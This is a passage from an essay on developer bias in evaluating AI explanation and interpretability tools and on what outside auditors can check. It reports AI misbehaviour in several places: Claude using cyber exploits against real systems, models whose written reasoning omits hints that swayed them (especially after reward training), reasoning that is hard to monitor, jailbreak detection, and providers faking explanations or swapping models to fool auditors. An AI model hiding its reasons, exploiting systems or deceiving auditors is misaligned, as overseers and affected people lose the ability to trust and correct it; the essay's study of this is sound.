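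A tester can also exploit this. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, drew up 18 combinations of settings from common practice, varying the number of pixels deleted at each step, what replaced them, and whether to rescale the explanation's values. They then searched for the combination that gave the result they wanted. The table shows the scores on images of handwritten digits when they changed only what replaced the deleted pixels. Lower scores are better.

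| Explanation method | Replacing pixels with noise | Replacing pixels with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation went from last place to first. On a set of chest X-rays, the researchers could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, saliency won under every combination they selected, although one combination cut its lead over Kernel SHAP to almost nothing.

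Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest running every reasonable combination of settings and reporting each method's average rank. This would leave a developer much less room to pick a flattering set-up, but it takes far more computing, and somebody still has to decide which combinations are reasonable.

With newer tools, developers can also choose when to stop training. Bazzani and Mossing tested the activation-to-text method at different points in its training, on tasks such as spotting when a model had silently made something up. Every score improved early on, but further training made some worse. A developer could therefore stop at whichever point gave the best result on the score it planned to publish.

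### Choices that readers can't see

Suppose a developer runs ten tests and reports only the best result. If a useless tool has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

These numbers are invented too, and real tests often share data and models, which would make the true figure lower. Still, a developer who never falsifies anything could pass bad tools about as often as the supplier in the earlier example. If good tools pass each test 90 per cent of the time, a pass on one test the developer had named in advance would raise a reader's confidence that the tool is good from 50 to 90 per cent. A pass on the best of ten would raise it only to about 61 per cent. Publishing all ten results would fix most of this problem, because a useless tool would pass three or more of them only about 7 per cent of the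 time.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, describe the same habit in medical statistics. Researchers try many methods and, under pressure to publish or to please a client, present only the most favourable result. To measure the resulting bias, Boulesteix and Strobl ran 124 variants of classification methods on genetic data, including data they had shuffled at random. Shuffling removes any real pattern, so a variant that looks accurate on the shuffled data does so by chance.

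Publishing the code is only a limited safeguard. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), a paper on recommendation systems, notes that rerunning someone's code can reproduce the result without showing that the set-up was sound. If a developer ran ten tests and published only the best one, a reader who reran it would get the same score and still not know about the other nine.

Readers can sometimes correct for the bias, though. Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks on software for matching short stretches of DNA. Every speaker showed a table that ranked their own program first and another program, Bowtie, second, and the blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. A developer usually has no reason to favour one rival over another, so its comparison of two rivals is more credible than a comparison of either with its own tool.

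### Developer bias in other fields

Researchers have measured developer bias by comparing developers' results with other people's. The three cases below come from biology, education and medicine, and none concerns explanation tools.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examines methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. It covers 19 pairs of methods that the newer method's developers had compared and that others later compared again. Some of these later comparisons came from people introducing a third method, who had no stake in either of the first two. The newer method won in 18 of the 19 papers that introduced it (94.7 per cent), but in only 64.3 per cent of the 77 later comparisons. The newer methods did tend to be better, but not as often as their developers reported.

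These figures give a rough estimate of how informative a developer's claim was. If the later comparisons were right, a newer method had about a 64 per cent chance of being better before anyone read its developers' paper. Their claim of a win would raise this only to about 68 per cent (0.643 ÷ 0.947), even if developers never overlooked a real improvement. They would also have claimed a win for at least 85 per cent of the methods that were no better, much worse than the invented figure of 60 per cent.

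The estimate is crude, since some pairs appear in many more of the later comparisons than others. Buchka and colleagues also acknowledge that the person who extracted the data expected to find bias and knew which papers were which. Even so, the estimate is probably the best guide to bias in evaluations of explanation methods, which also come mainly from researchers who compare their new method with older ones on tests they choose themselves. The bias very likely runs in the same direction there, though its size may differ.

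Buchka's team also quotes a 2011 article by Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, likewise called *The self-assessment trap*. It reported that most methods do not come first on every measure when more than two measures are used. In the DNA study, the developers' win rate fell to 83.2 per cent when Buchka's team counted each part of a paper separately. Developers were reporting some losses, but readers who looked only at the overall ranking would have missed them.

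In education, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same school programmes, using a US government archive. Studies that the developer had run or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. Because the comparison was between studies of the same programme, the difference can't be explained by developers having better programmes. According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, an earlier draft of the paper covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, with both kinds available for 18 programmes.

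Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers leave disappointing studies unpublished. Developers also often write their own tests for pupils. Cheung and Slavin's review of 645 education studies, summarised in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. The factor of 1.7 means little for software that explains models, but the problem of developers writing their own tests applies well there too. Developers often devise both the explanation tool and the measure of its success, and they have no equivalent of a state reading exam to check it against.

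The medical case involves a single product, a model from the software company Epic Systems that warns US hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the same scale as the CHIVE scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported a score of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

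Most of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored any warning that came after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

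A single retest wasn't conclusive either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, and the top of that range matches Epic's own best figure. Epic then built a second version and reported 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and got 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the results supported the developer's figures.

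The second version scored well, but when the alarm was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The outside testers also followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at the Michigan hospital. Wong and colleagues disclose this, but it shows that a developer's choices can carry over into an independent test.

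One product can't show how often developers exaggerate. The sepsis case is closest to the lender's situation in another way, because the vendor sells a proprietary system to organisations that then use it on people. But a patient's sepsis eventually shows up in the hospital's records. Nothing that happens to the applicant later will reveal why the model refused her, so a misleading definition of a good explanation could last much longer.

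### Explanation tools that others retested

There is some direct evidence on explanation tools. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons (individual units) in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activity from its explanation, and scored the explanation by how closely the predictions correlated with the real activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent.

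Even these were often wrong. The neurons responded to only 64 per cent of the words and phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only half of what the neurons responded to. One neuron supposedly stood for days of the week but didn't respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence. When the researchers changed neurons' values to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly, they found no evidence that the neurons played the role the explanations described.

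The original score had missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Few random excerpts mention 2001, so they would rarely reveal the mistake. Among the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new one. This is weaker evidence against the original score than it seems, because the explanations had all scored between 0.8 and 1 and so differed little. Bills and colleagues had also claimed only that a high-scoring explanation accounts for most of what activates the neuron most strongly.

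*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) retested LIT and Patchscopes, two methods that turn activations into text. Earlier work had evaluated them with questions such as which currency a country uses, where the method receives the activations of a model that has just read the country's name. As a control, Li's team gave the question and the original text to an ordinary copy of the model, without any activations. With Llama 3.1, LIT answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly, Patchscopes 38 per cent and the control 64 per cent. With another model, Ministral, the control scored higher than both methods. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method has revealed anything about the model beyond the text the model was given.

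Karvonen and colleagues reported that activation oracles work far beyond the tasks they were trained on and can uncover secret knowledge trained into a model. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the oracles they had released for Qwen3 models. The answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when the testers pushed for specifics, they were confident but made up. Many apparent successes can be explained by the oracle paraphrasing nearby words, which it was trained mostly to predict.

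How well activation oracles work is still an open question. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the testers said they had found it very difficult to evaluate the oracles' performance. Karvonen then mentored a follow-up project, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), which included oracles that read several layers of a model at once and a way to gauge an oracle's uncertainty by sampling several answers. The testers and developers were also connected, since Neel Nanda supervised both the critical test and the follow-up.

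These retests show that self-assessments of explanation tools can be too favourable, but not how often they are. Researchers are more likely to retest a tool they already doubt, and a retest that confirms the developer's result is harder to publish. A fair estimate would need to apply something like Buchka's design to many explanation methods and count every later comparison.

### Bias without dishonesty

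Little of this evidence points to fraud. Rebecca Wolf, who led the education study, told The Hechinger Report that some cases probably involved fraud, but that developers mostly believe in their products and want a study that "puts the best face forward". The remedy depends on which kind of bias is at work.

Some organisations use audits to mislead. Ojewale and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which an internal audit gives false assurance. If the lender ran a test, saw the postcode at the top of the list and published a different test instead, better methods wouldn't help, and somebody would need the power to inspect its records.

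Even honest developers can overrate their own methods, and this bias is harder to notice. Buchka and colleagues point out that when a new method does badly, its developers look for a bug, but when a rival does badly, they tend to accept the result. The bugs they fix are real, but errors that make their own method look good don't get the same attention. Registering the tests and analysis in advance would limit this bias, and Wolf's team recommends it for education studies.

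Developers also know how to get the best out of their own tool, and may run rival tools on default settings. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) found that even experts' results can differ by up to 5 per cent in accuracy because of how they tune the settings. It recommends that researchers spend as much effort on tuning rival methods as on tuning their own. The DREAM challenges in systems biology, which Simply Statistics describes, avoid the problem by having the organisers fix the assessment and each developer submit an entry, so every method is run by an expert who wants it to win.

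Blind spots are harder to fix, because a developer can't disclose a problem that it hasn't noticed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) acknowledges that Fraser-Taliente's team listed its method's limitations, but objects to using reconstruction as the criterion. A text that can be used to rebuild an activation identifies it, but may not describe what the activation does in the model. Similarly, a passport number identifies a traveller but not her reason for travelling. An outside tester who accepted the same criterion would also miss the problem, while a sceptical employee of the developer might catch it. Li's control required someone to think of leaving the activations out, but it didn't require special access to anyone's model or records.

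## The argument for developers assessing their own tools

Developers can usually test an explanation tool better than anyone else. They have full access to the model, they know where the tool tends to fail, they can test early and often, and they need the tool to work for their own purposes. These advantages don't guarantee an honest report, but developers do sometimes publish unfavorable results about their own tools, and they can make their tests easier for others to check.

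### The developer's advantages

The lender can rerun its model with a different postcode, search the training data for postcodes, and compare the model with earlier versions. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that outside auditors can do none of this if they see only a model's outputs, and that companies often protect training data as a trade secret. The company that sold the lender its explanation software doesn't have this advantage either. But even with access, the lender can decide not to run a good test, and outsiders don't always need access to run one. Korznikov and colleagues exposed the weakness of several leading autoencoder designs with artificial data that anyone could generate.

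Developers also see failures that never reach a paper. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a flaw in the usual way of scoring sparse autoencoders, which is to average the interpretability ratings of the dictionary entries. If nearly every entry responded to its own particular pair of words, while a few entries that nobody could interpret did all the reconstruction of the activations, the average would be excellent but the tool would be close to useless. The team had trained many autoencoders and kept finding entries that were active very often and seemed to mean nothing, so it recommended also weighting each entry's score by how often the entry is active. Someone who had only read about autoencoders might not have thought of that. Unfortunately, developers can also use what they know about a tool's flaws to avoid the tests that would reveal them.

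Timing is another advantage. Raji's team notes that outside audits tend to happen after launch, when a system has already affected people, whereas an internal audit can lead a company to abandon a product before launch. A lender that retrains its model every week could also repeat its checks every week, which an outside auditor is unlikely to do. But a developer who runs the same test repeatedly will start building the tool to pass it, and the score will then rise whether or not the explanations become more accurate.

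Finally, developers increasingly need tools that work. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason Lindsey gives is that Claude has actually misbehaved, including by using cyber exploits against real people and systems, and Anthropic wants to know why. A tool that produced made-up explanations would seriously hinder this work.

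However, Lindsey also counts explaining the causes of misbehaviour to the public as part of this work. A false but reassuring explanation of Claude's misbehaviour could benefit Anthropic, at least until someone discovered it was false.

### Why bad news is more believable

The supplier in the earlier invented example fails 5 per cent of good tools and 40 per cent of bad ones. With the same symbols as before, a reader who hears of a fail should have this much confidence in the tool:

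P(good | fail) = p(1 − a) ÷ (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

For a reader who starts at even odds:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.025 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 0.11

When the supplier reports a fail, the reader's confidence that the tool is good drops from 50 to about 11 per cent, because a bad tool is eight times as likely as a good one to fail. A pass is weaker evidence, since a good tool is only about 1.6 times as likely as a bad one to pass. The supplier's fails are so informative because it wanted the tool to pass, could choose the settings, and had a strong reason to look for a bug when the result came out badly.

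This argument assumes that the supplier fails only 5 per cent of good tools. If it failed 20 per cent of them, a fail would lower the reader's confidence only to about 33 per cent. The supplier could fail that many if the test was too hard, or if it stood to gain from the bad news. A company about to launch version 2 of its software has a reason to publicise the faults of version 1, and a researcher can build a reputation by debunking a popular method.

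### Bad news that developers have published

Smith and colleagues' main result was a negative one about sparse autoencoders, a tool their team had invested in heavily and released for others to use. They wanted to know whether it could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't, so they tried using it to spot harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on some kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to trick a model into helping) and tested them on other kinds. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

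The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from labelled examples, without human interpretation. The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best single dictionary entry couldn't even separate the examples in the training set. A detector that combined about 20 entries did very well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected autoencoders to do better than probes on the unfamiliar prompts.

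The researchers then looked for something wrong with the comparison, as developers tend to do when their own method loses. Their autoencoders hadn't been trained on the chatbot's own conversations, so the researchers trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap. A negative result is much more convincing when the tool still loses after people who want it to work have tried to improve it than when it loses on default settings.

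The autoencoders' one success was revealing that, in an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could identify them by question marks alone. The team fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods could find flaws like this, and it also reports poor results from autoencoders as detectors. Two people worked on both this paper and the DeepMind study, so the support is only partly independent.

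Smith's team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, partly because of other groups' failures, and wrote that its own experiment wouldn't have been enough to change course. By December 2025, when the DeepMind group published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it had switched from ambitious attempts at reverse-engineering models to more immediate problems. The negative result helps to justify that switch, which is a small reason to discount the result.

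Anthropic has published unfavourable findings about its own model's explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the company tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. As *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the study, the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by somebody else or one hidden in metadata, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint when it had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese competitor. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Anthropic ranked its own model below a competitor's, unlike the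 speakers who each ranked their own DNA software first.

Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's figure. This doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the prompts, the model version and the way of judging all differed, and Young didn't test Claude. But it does suggest that a developer's unfavourable findings can be too pessimistic. Even at 74.8 per cent, the reasoning left out the hint's influence in a quarter of cases, so the general finding still holds.

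Using a rough keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes contained an acknowledgement of the hint, compared with only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A lender that pasted only the final answer into its refusal letters would lose most of the acknowledgements.

Anthropic has reported mixed results for its newer tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AI agents using their activation-to-text tool beat the alternatives on an auditing benchmark, but Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom had helped build the tool, found no benefit from it in CHIVE. Lindsey wrote in a December update that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part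 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested reading a model's individual neurons directly, a method they had recommended in a companion piece. This method generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone did this work in an Anthropic fellowship.

### The results that nobody sees

Readers can't tell whether a developer that reports three failures is withholding many more. They might even take its honesty about small faults as a sign of honesty about large ones, and so trust its favourable reports more than they should.

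DeepMind published its result in a collection of findings that the team hadn't thought suitable for a paper. Without that informal outlet, the result might have stayed inside the company. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers get little credit for publishing negative results or rechecking parts of old papers. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how models work internally.) They say much of what researchers know about the field's mistakes is scattered across forum posts, social media threads and private messages.

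The published failures above also come from research groups, mostly at large AI companies, which can gain some standing by reporting them. A small firm that sells explanation software to lenders has less to gain from reporting a failure and more to lose, so a lack of reported failures would not show that its software works.

### Making self-assessment checkable

A developer can publish its measure, settings and pass mark before it sees any results, which researchers call preregistration. This stops it from running ten tests and choosing the best one afterwards. It also lets readers learn from a missing result, which they otherwise wouldn't know was missing. Suppose readers know that the developer is running a particular test, and that it publishes every pass but only half of its fails. The chance of silence is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for a good tool and 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 for a bad one. Silence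 is still eight times as likely with a bad tool, so it lowers the reader's confidence to 11 per cent, just as an announced fail would.

Preregistration doesn't make the test better. A developer could register a test that almost any tool passes, or try the test in private and register it only after seeing a good result.

People tend to read what they expect into vague output. If a tool describes an activation as being about "where people live and what they can afford", a tester who knows that the model relies on postcodes may count that as correct, while one who doesn't know may think of rent. Auditing games avoid this by keeping the planted behaviour secret from the investigators. Lan and colleagues also mention leaderboards with private test data, and InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial models whose internal mechanisms researchers already know. Hidden information can leak, for instance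 if test questions end up in a tool's training data, so they recommend confirming doubtful results on data that the developer has had less chance to see. The bigger limitation is that these tests require a known answer, which nobody has for the applicant's refusal.

If a developer releases its code, data and raw outputs, outsiders can find bugs and repeat the analysis with different settings. They still can't see the tests the developer left out or, in Anthropic's case, use the released tool on Claude itself.

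**Reporting every metric.** With raw outputs, an evaluator can also score the same behaviour in several ways. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 responses from the hint experiment, all cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer. Three automatic judges then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed anything it missed to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer or only mentioned it in passing. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge counted as acknowledging the hint.

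| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen ranked first of the 12 models when the panel judged and seventh when Claude did, while OLMo rose from ninth to third. Qwen's developer could truthfully advertise a score of 98.9 per cent. The judges disagreed most about hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion. For these hints, the panel accepted 883 responses that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only 2 that the panel rejected.

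A developer that had to report all three figures couldn't report only the most flattering one. Readers would still need to decide which definition they cared about. The applicant would probably want Claude's, since she is asking for the reasons behind her refusal, not everything the model mentioned. All three judges also rely only on the written text, so they could share a mistake that reporting all three figures wouldn't reveal.

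Raji and colleagues propose that a team of employees, separate from the people building the product, should audit it throughout development. Each stage produces documents that together make up the audit report. The researchers call the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think people are more likely to accept an audit's findings if it follows a fixed procedure. One of their models is the medical device industry, where manufacturers must keep a running file of each device's design, reviews and tests. If the lender kept such a file, it would have the model version, settings and raw output available when the applicant complained, and an outside auditor could use the file too. Raji and colleagues see internal audits as a complement to external ones.

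Having an internal team run the test means the tool's builders don't assess their own work, but the team still works for the company and reports mainly to colleagues. Even if the team tells the lender that the list of reasons is wrong, the lender can keep sending the list.

**Structured outside review.** Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers would keep reviewing interpretability claims after publication. Their paper opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because of the methods they used. The platform would collect replications, failed attempts and criticisms, turn the lessons into guidelines, and record which claims depend on which assumptions. If researchers showed that a popular score can't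 distinguish a real autoencoder from a partly random one, the platform could flag every claim that relied on that score.

They illustrate the idea with an imaginary audit. A study claims to have found the parts of a model that recognise a likely heart attack from a short description of the patient. It uses activation patching, which works like this:

1. Change the key symptoms in the description so that the model is less likely to label the case urgent.
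2. Run the model on the changed description, but copy in the activations of one part of the model from the original run.
3. See whether this restores the urgent label, and repeat for the other parts.

The auditors check the data, rerun the experiment on similar prompts and get similar results. But the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent", which can rise for the wrong reason. Suppose that the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" 20 per cent each before patching, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, and 40 per cent each afterwards. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, yet the model still doesn't prefer it. The auditors therefore look at the gap between the model's raw scores, z, for the two labels:

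Δℓ = z(urgent) − z(non-urgent)

With these made-up percentages, the gap is zero both before and after patching. In the imaginary audit, several parts that had looked important have negligible or negative scores on this measure, so the study's central claim fails. Rerunning the released code would only have confirmed the published numbers, because the study used the wrong measure.

Some researchers may feel that the field is too young or changing too quickly for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as activation patching will probably last, and that the guidelines can start small and change as people learn more. That seems reasonable. Getting people to take part will be harder, since the platform has no users yet and the team lists enforcement as an unsolved problem. The team also acknowledges that exhaustive tests may cost too much on the largest models. Even if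 the platform succeeds, it would review only published research, and a lender has no obligation to publish how it produced one woman's refusal letter.

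## What an outside auditor can verify at each level of access

An outside auditor investigating the applicant's complaint might get anything from decision letters to the lender's model, training data and internal records. More access lets the auditor answer more questions, but even full access leaves a few unanswered.

### Decisions and explanations only

Suppose a consumer group can't run the lender's model but has collected letters from thousands of applicants, along with the data each person submitted. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg calculate how many cases such an auditor needs in order to check the explanations against the decisions.

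An explanation for a case x can be written as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ), where Rₓ is a region of similar cases around x and gₓ is a simple rule that should agree with the model f throughout that region. For a refused applicant, the region might contain everyone who earns €20,000 to €24,000, owes more than €8,000 and has spent less than a year in their job, with "refuse" as the rule. Researchers call this kind of explanation an anchor, meaning a set of conditions under which the decision nearly always stays the same. LIME and gradient-based methods also fit the definition, with a linear formula as the rule.

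The analysis uses three quantities, in which x and x′ are cases drawn at random from the population:

Local loss: L(x) = P(gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ)

Explainability loss: L_γ = P(L(x) ≥ γ)

Locality: λ = the smallest value of P(x′ is in Rₓ) for any x

The local loss is the share of cases in the region that the rule gets wrong. The explainability loss is the share of explanations whose local loss reaches γ, a threshold the auditor chooses. This measure is less simple than an average, but it distinguishes a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The locality is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region.

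Only other cases inside a region can test its rule. If the applicant's region holds one millionth of all cases and the group has 10,000 letters, an average of 0.01 other cases fall inside it, so there is a 99 per cent chance that no other case tests her rule. Pooling the letters doesn't help much. If every region is this small, about 100 of the 10,000 explanations will have another case in their region, and nearly all of those will have just one. One case isn't enough to distinguish a rule that is wrong 5 per cent of the time from one that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The group would need about 100 million letters to get 100 test cases into every region.

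Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no cleverer way of pooling the evidence gets round this. The auditor is allowed some error, both in the threshold γ and in the estimated share of bad explanations, and ε is the larger of these two tolerances. For any auditing method, and for almost any population of cases, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate falls outside the tolerances at least a third of the time whenever the number of cases n satisfies:

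n ≤ c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and the theorem covers tolerances below 1/48 and values of γ below 1/3. When ε is small, the auditor needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. The proof uses a family of models built so that a handful of cases from one region gives no information about which model the lender has. The share of bad explanations is about half for some of these models and slightly more than half for others. The explanations are the same for every model and don't depend on it, so the lender could have made them up.

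The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that every lender's explanations are this hard to check. Its constants are also loose. With regions of one millionth and tolerances of 0.01, the theorem guarantees failure only for samples of up to about 13,000 cases, far fewer than the 1/λ scaling suggests.

There is a matching upper bound. An auditor can split the cases into two groups and use the second group to test the explanations given to the first. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes at most

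1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimated share. With γ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.25, the second term is 40,000 if every region holds at least 1 per cent of the population, and 400 million if the smallest holds one millionth. So auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

A simple rule rarely fits a large region of a complicated model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with artificial data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear rule that applies within a ball either gets at least a sixth of the ball's cases wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 1.6 million with 14 features and one in 1.2 billion with 20. Real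 credit data don't lie on spheres, and the two researchers accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, but they expect much worse results for images.

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Learning Conditional Averages*. They study how to estimate the average decision in the region around each case, as an auditor of anchors must. The data needed grow with the number of cases that lie outside one another's regions and whose own regions contain both approvals and refusals. Many small, separate regions therefore require a lot of data.

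An explanation that passes an audit could still mislead. Suppose everyone who meets its stated conditions on income and debt also lives in a postcode that the model penalises. The explanation would correctly predict that the model refuses them all, even though the model refuses them because of their postcodes. For reasons like this, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a successful audit necessary but not sufficient for trust.

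Their result also leaves out SHAP and other methods based on Shapley values, which give neither a region nor a rule. The list in the lender's letter may well come from SHAP. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, covers these methods. It assumes that the explanation is true and asks what the recipient learns from it. The analysis starts with all the models the recipient considers possible and removes those that would give this applicant a different score. An explanation is informative if it then rules out some further pattern of decisions on a random sample of other people.

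If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, the applicant's SHAP values don't rule out any pattern of decisions on a finite sample, because a deep enough tree can reproduce any such pattern and still have the same SHAP values for the applicant. So the consumer group could never collect a set of decisions that contradicted the lender's list, as long as some tree could have produced that list. The SHAP values do become informative if the group knows that the tree has, say, at most five levels.

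### Explanations that are true

Truthful explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who chooses which applications to submit and gets a decision and a truthful explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that two applications identical except for that feature can get different decisions.

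Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs that differ only in the feature. If 1 per cent of such pairs get different decisions, about 300 pairs give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With counterfactual explanations and a linear model, a single application is enough. The model computes a weighted sum w·x + b and decides by its sign, and the closest application x′ with the opposite decision lies in the direction of the weights:

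x′ − x = −((w·x + b) ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

The postcode has a weight of zero if the closest accepted application has a higher income, a smaller debt and exactly the same postcode value, and a nonzero weight if that value differs at all.

Other explanations help less reliably. In the worst case, an anchor gives the auditor no information beyond the decision itself, although in an experiment on income data, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For a decision tree, the explanation is the application's path through the tree. On credit default data, with a tree 15 levels deep, an auditor who saw the paths needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used the person's sex, compared with 905 using random pairs.

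The single-query result depends on the model being linear. Günther and colleagues find that, for complicated models, a counterfactual is uninformative if it can be any application that would have succeeded. It is more informative if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because then every application nearer to the applicant's own must also fail. The search methods that lenders would use in practice don't guarantee this.

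All of this assumes an honest provider. Researchers have shown that providers can produce misleading explanations, and Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a remote user can't rule this out from a single explanation. *XAudit* acknowledges that if a provider answers every query with a different model from the one it deploys, the auditor can't detect the switch. It suggests giving the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

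### Free queries

Black-box access lets the auditor run the lender's model on any application, including invented ones, and this removes the main obstacle for the consumer group. The auditor no longer has to wait for real applicants to fall into a tiny region, because it can create as many as it likes there. Suppose that the lender says a rule holds for a share τ of the cases in its region, and the auditor measures a share τ̂ in n sampled cases. *XAudit* uses a standard bound on the error:

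P(|τ − τ̂| ≥ Δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Δ²n)

About 740 queries are therefore enough to measure the rule's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however small the region is.

But the invented applicants have to resemble real ones. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) describes an experiment with a simple approximation to a model, like the one LIME produces. Most of the sampled points were some distance from the case being explained, where the approximation agreed better with the model. The overall score was correct for that sample, but it didn't show that the agreement was worse near the case, which is the part the applicant cares about.

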